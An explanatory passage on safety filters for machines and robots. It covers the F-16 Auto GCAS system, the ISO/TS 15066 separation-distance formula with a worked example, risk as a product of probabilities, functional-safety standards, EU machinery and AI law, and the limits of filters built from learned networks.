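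Both organisations helped develop the system. Their totals don't include how often it failed to prevent a crash or intervened needlessly, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The laboratory says flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

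Use of Auto GCAS is still spreading. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of jet. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported that Israel's F-16s would soon get it too.

Older aircraft are harder to equip, because the filter needs controls that a computer can operate. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* describes the loss of a Taiwanese jet without the system in January 2026. Taiwan had already upgraded its older F-16s, but their analogue flight controls need new wiring, structural work and a special computer before they can run Auto GCAS. According to reports from Taiwan, the work will be finished in 2028. Auto GCAS might not have saved the lost jet, because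 it is designed to stay inactive if a fault affects equipment it needs, and the pilot had reported a computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude.

### Robots near people

Factories use a similar filter called speed and separation monitoring. A sensor measures the distance between a person and a robot, and the robot slows or stops before the distance becomes too short. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, calculates the minimum distance as

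S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a worker at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 s to stop at a constant deceleration. If nothing measures the worker's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk towards the robot.

| Term | What it covers | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
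| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far part of the body can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's position | 0.02 m |
| S | Minimum distance | 1.86 m |

The last three values before the total are assumptions for this example. In practice they depend on the sensor, its mounting and the robot.

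At half the speed, with the same deceleration, the arm stops in 0.15 s and the minimum distance falls to about 1.46 m. A robot can therefore keep working as someone approaches if it slows down. Most of the remaining distance comes from the allowance for reach and the position errors, which don't shrink with speed, so a better sensor may reduce the distance more than better brakes would.

The result holds only under the formula's assumptions. A worker running at 2.5 m/s would cover 1 m in the 0.4 s before the arm stops, 36 cm more than the formula allows. The formula also doesn't account for a part that flies out of the gripper.

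ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition moved the requirements for robots that share space with people from ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2, which covers complete robot installations. These requirements include speed and separation monitoring, so engineers working to the new edition should take the exact terms and values of its formula from Part 2.

Auto GCAS and the factory filter each protect against one narrow hazard, hitting the ground for the first and hitting a person for the second. Both use a simple model with a margin for error and have a fallback that engineers can test in advance. A robot tidying a kitchen may have none of these advantages.

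The factory filter can intervene early because a needless stop delays work by a few seconds. Auto GCAS waits almost until the last moment because pilots would lose trust in it if it intervened needlessly. The right balance between false acceptances and false refusals therefore depends on the effects of an interruption, and can't be determined from the classifier alone.

### Risk as a product

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. Its standards require engineers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, not to zero, and to show that they have done so. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability.

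Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, work out where a filter fits into this. They write the acceptance criterion, the limit that the risk has to meet, as a product of four factors:

A_H = P_S|C · P_C|E · P_E|HB · R_HB

R_HB is how often the machine behaves hazardously. P_E|HB is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event. P_C|E is the probability that the event cannot be controlled, and P_S|C is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

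Suppose a delivery cart's learned controller heads somewhere it shouldn't once in 100 hours, and a person is in the way one time in ten. Without a filter, half of the events with a person in the way end in a collision, and one collision in five causes a severe injury. The rate is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0001 severe injuries per hour, or one in 10,000 hours.

A filter mainly lowers P_C|E, because it keeps the machine in states from which it can still avoid harm. If the filter fails in 2% of critical events, the cart causes one severe injury in 250,000 hours. If the acceptable rate is one severe injury in ten million hours, the filter may fail in only one in 2,000 critical events. Showing this by direct testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 6,000 independent critical events without a failure.

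Engineers can also reduce the other factors. A fence makes a person less likely to be in the way, and a lighter or slower cart does less damage. These measures may be cheaper than improving the filter from 2% to 0.05%, and they still work when the filter fails.

Hess and colleagues argue that filters should be part of safety engineering because they turn a written requirement into a limit that a computer enforces. The safe set and the assumed disturbances are explicit, so an assessor can examine them even if the main controller is a black box. One proof might also cover a class of situations that engineers would otherwise have to test separately.

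In the ideal case, a filter reduces P_C|E to zero. Hess and colleagues say that this requires complete knowledge of the disturbances and the possible states and actions, accurate measurements, and a certified safe set. They call this case an idealisation that real machines can only approach. Their analysis also assumes that the machine knows exactly what state it is in and which states are harmful. This assumption leaves out the hardest part of the problem for a filter that works from camera images, because its classifier has to recognise harmful states.

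Engineers must still identify the hazards and define the operating domain before they can build the filter's safe set. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing but don't say by how much. They warn that certifying the safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller itself.

### What the standards ask of a safety function

A safety function is a specific action that a control system performs to prevent harm, such as stopping an arm when somebody comes too close. Several standards and guidance documents apply to such functions:

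| Document | Scope | What it asks or advises |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Identify hazards, assign each safety function a required reliability, and document the evidence at every stage |
| ISO 13849 | Control systems of machinery | Design each safety function to a required performance level, from a to e |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Look for hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation |
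| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety-related systems | Monitor the AI, limit what it can do, and provide a backup that can take over |

IEC 61508 expresses the required reliability as one of four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 3 fewer than one per ten million. Performance level d in ISO 13849 covers the same range of failure rates as level 2. The standards also require a disciplined development process. For higher levels, IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, such as mathematical proofs.

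A trained classifier fits this system badly. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement such as "stop if the distance is below 1.86 m" to a line of code and a test of that line. For a classifier that recognises spills, much of the requirement exists only in the labelled images. Hess and colleagues note that the safety argument depends on whether the data are representative, and that rare cases near the edge of the operating domain are the hardest to collect. Conditions can also change after the robot enters service, until the data no longer represent them.

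Running a safety function on two processors, the usual remedy for hardware failures, doesn't help either. It protects against hardware failures because both processors are unlikely to break at the same moment. But if a network can't recognise a glass door, both copies of it will miss the door.

ISO 21448 describes this problem better, because a classifier can miss the door even when nothing is faulty. Under the standard, engineers keep searching for situations that cause such errors and revise the design or the operating domain. Hess and colleagues point out that this process can't guarantee finding every such situation. The standard was written for road vehicles, so robot makers can borrow its method but can't simply claim to comply with it.

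ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing methods can assure its safety. The first class can be assured under existing safety standards. The second cannot be fully assured under those standards, but engineers can identify other suitable methods. For the third, no adequate set of methods is known. Under this scheme, a small network with a proven barrier function is more likely to be accepted than a world model with hundreds of millions of parameters.

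The report recommends an architecture much like Simplex, in which a monitor checks the learned component and a backup system takes over when a safety condition fails. This makes a good case for putting a filter around a learned policy, but it doesn't help much if the monitor is also learned.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 manufacturers are still selling robots under the directive.

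Under the regulation, software can be a safety component, so a filter sold separately to perform a safety function can itself be a regulated product. Part A of Annex I lists products that a manufacturer may not certify alone. An independent body must examine the design, assess the manufacturer's quality system or verify the individual unit. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery with such systems built in, although the independent assessment then covers only those systems.

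The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" clearly covers a classifier that keeps learning after its sale. The wording is less clear about whether it also covers a network whose weights are fixed after training, as they are in most of the filters researchers have tested. A manufacturer would need to settle this with an assessment body before relying on self-certification.

If a learned policy only performs the task and a rule-based filter ensures safety, these two entries don't seem to apply, since no learned part ensures a safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to keep the filter simple. The regulation's other safety requirements still apply. For example, a self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. Such machines must also be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and the manufacturer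 must keep the data for a year.

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent assessment under one of the product laws the Act lists, including machinery law. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under that text, a learned filter on the Machinery Regulation's list would have to comply with both regulations.

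The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, so manufacturers can no longer rely on the 2024 text for when these duties begin or how they apply to machinery. In both versions, legal classification determines who must assess the filter and what evidence they can demand, but it doesn't provide a method for proving that a world model is accurate.

### When the filter is a large network too

The case for run time assurance depends on the filter being smaller, and so easier to verify, than the controller it supervises. Auto GCAS has one manoeuvre, a terrain map and a model of how the aircraft flies, and engineers can check each of these without understanding the pilot. A latent safety filter may contain a vision network, a world model, a failure classifier, a value network and a learned fallback policy. Together these can be as hard to verify as the policy they supervise.

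Some of the original advantage remains, because the filter's designers can still ignore the task and let the filter err toward rejecting actions. A task policy has to find a good action, whereas a filter can reject any action whose safety is uncertain, as long as the fallback is safe. Designers can also use one filter for many tasks, so the work of testing it benefits more than one of them.

A proof about a filter can still hold after the robot's controller changes. A learned filter largely loses this advantage too, because its measured error rate applies only to the controller it was tested with. A company that updates its robot's policy every month would have to remeasure the filter's error rate every month.

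A second large network may also repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose a policy proposes an unsafe action in one decision out of 1,000, and its filter misses one unsafe action in 100. If the errors are independent, an unsafe action gets through once in 100,000 decisions. But if half of the policy's unsafe proposals occur because it can't detect glass, and the filter uses the same vision network and can't detect it either, an unsafe action gets through about once in 2,000 decisions. Different sensors and training data reduce this overlap, but engineers have to measure how much remains.

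The factory formula shows how a learned part can undermine a simple rule. If a camera and neural network replace the laser scanner, the formula stays the same, and an engineer can enter the network's typical position error as Z_d. But Z_d assumes that the sensor has detected the person. If the network misses somebody crouching behind a crate, no realistic value of Z_d covers the error. The arithmetic is still as easy to verify, but the worker's safety depends on the network detecting them.

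Engineers can recover much of the original argument by limiting what the learned part can decide. In Zhong and colleagues' design, trained networks rank the candidate actions, but only a geometric shield can approve one. A learned classifier could also work alongside such a shield, rejecting further actions but never overriding the shield's rejections. If the classifier then misses a spill risk, the robot may spill something, but the limits on distance, speed and force still hold.

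This arrangement requires the simple shield to use sensor data that don't depend on the learned part. The shield must also check that the fallback is safe, because each refusal by the classifier triggers the fallback. If both conditions are met, engineers can verify the shield in the traditional way and make strong claims about collisions and force. Their claims about spills, or any other harm that only the classifier can recognise, still rest on measured error rates.
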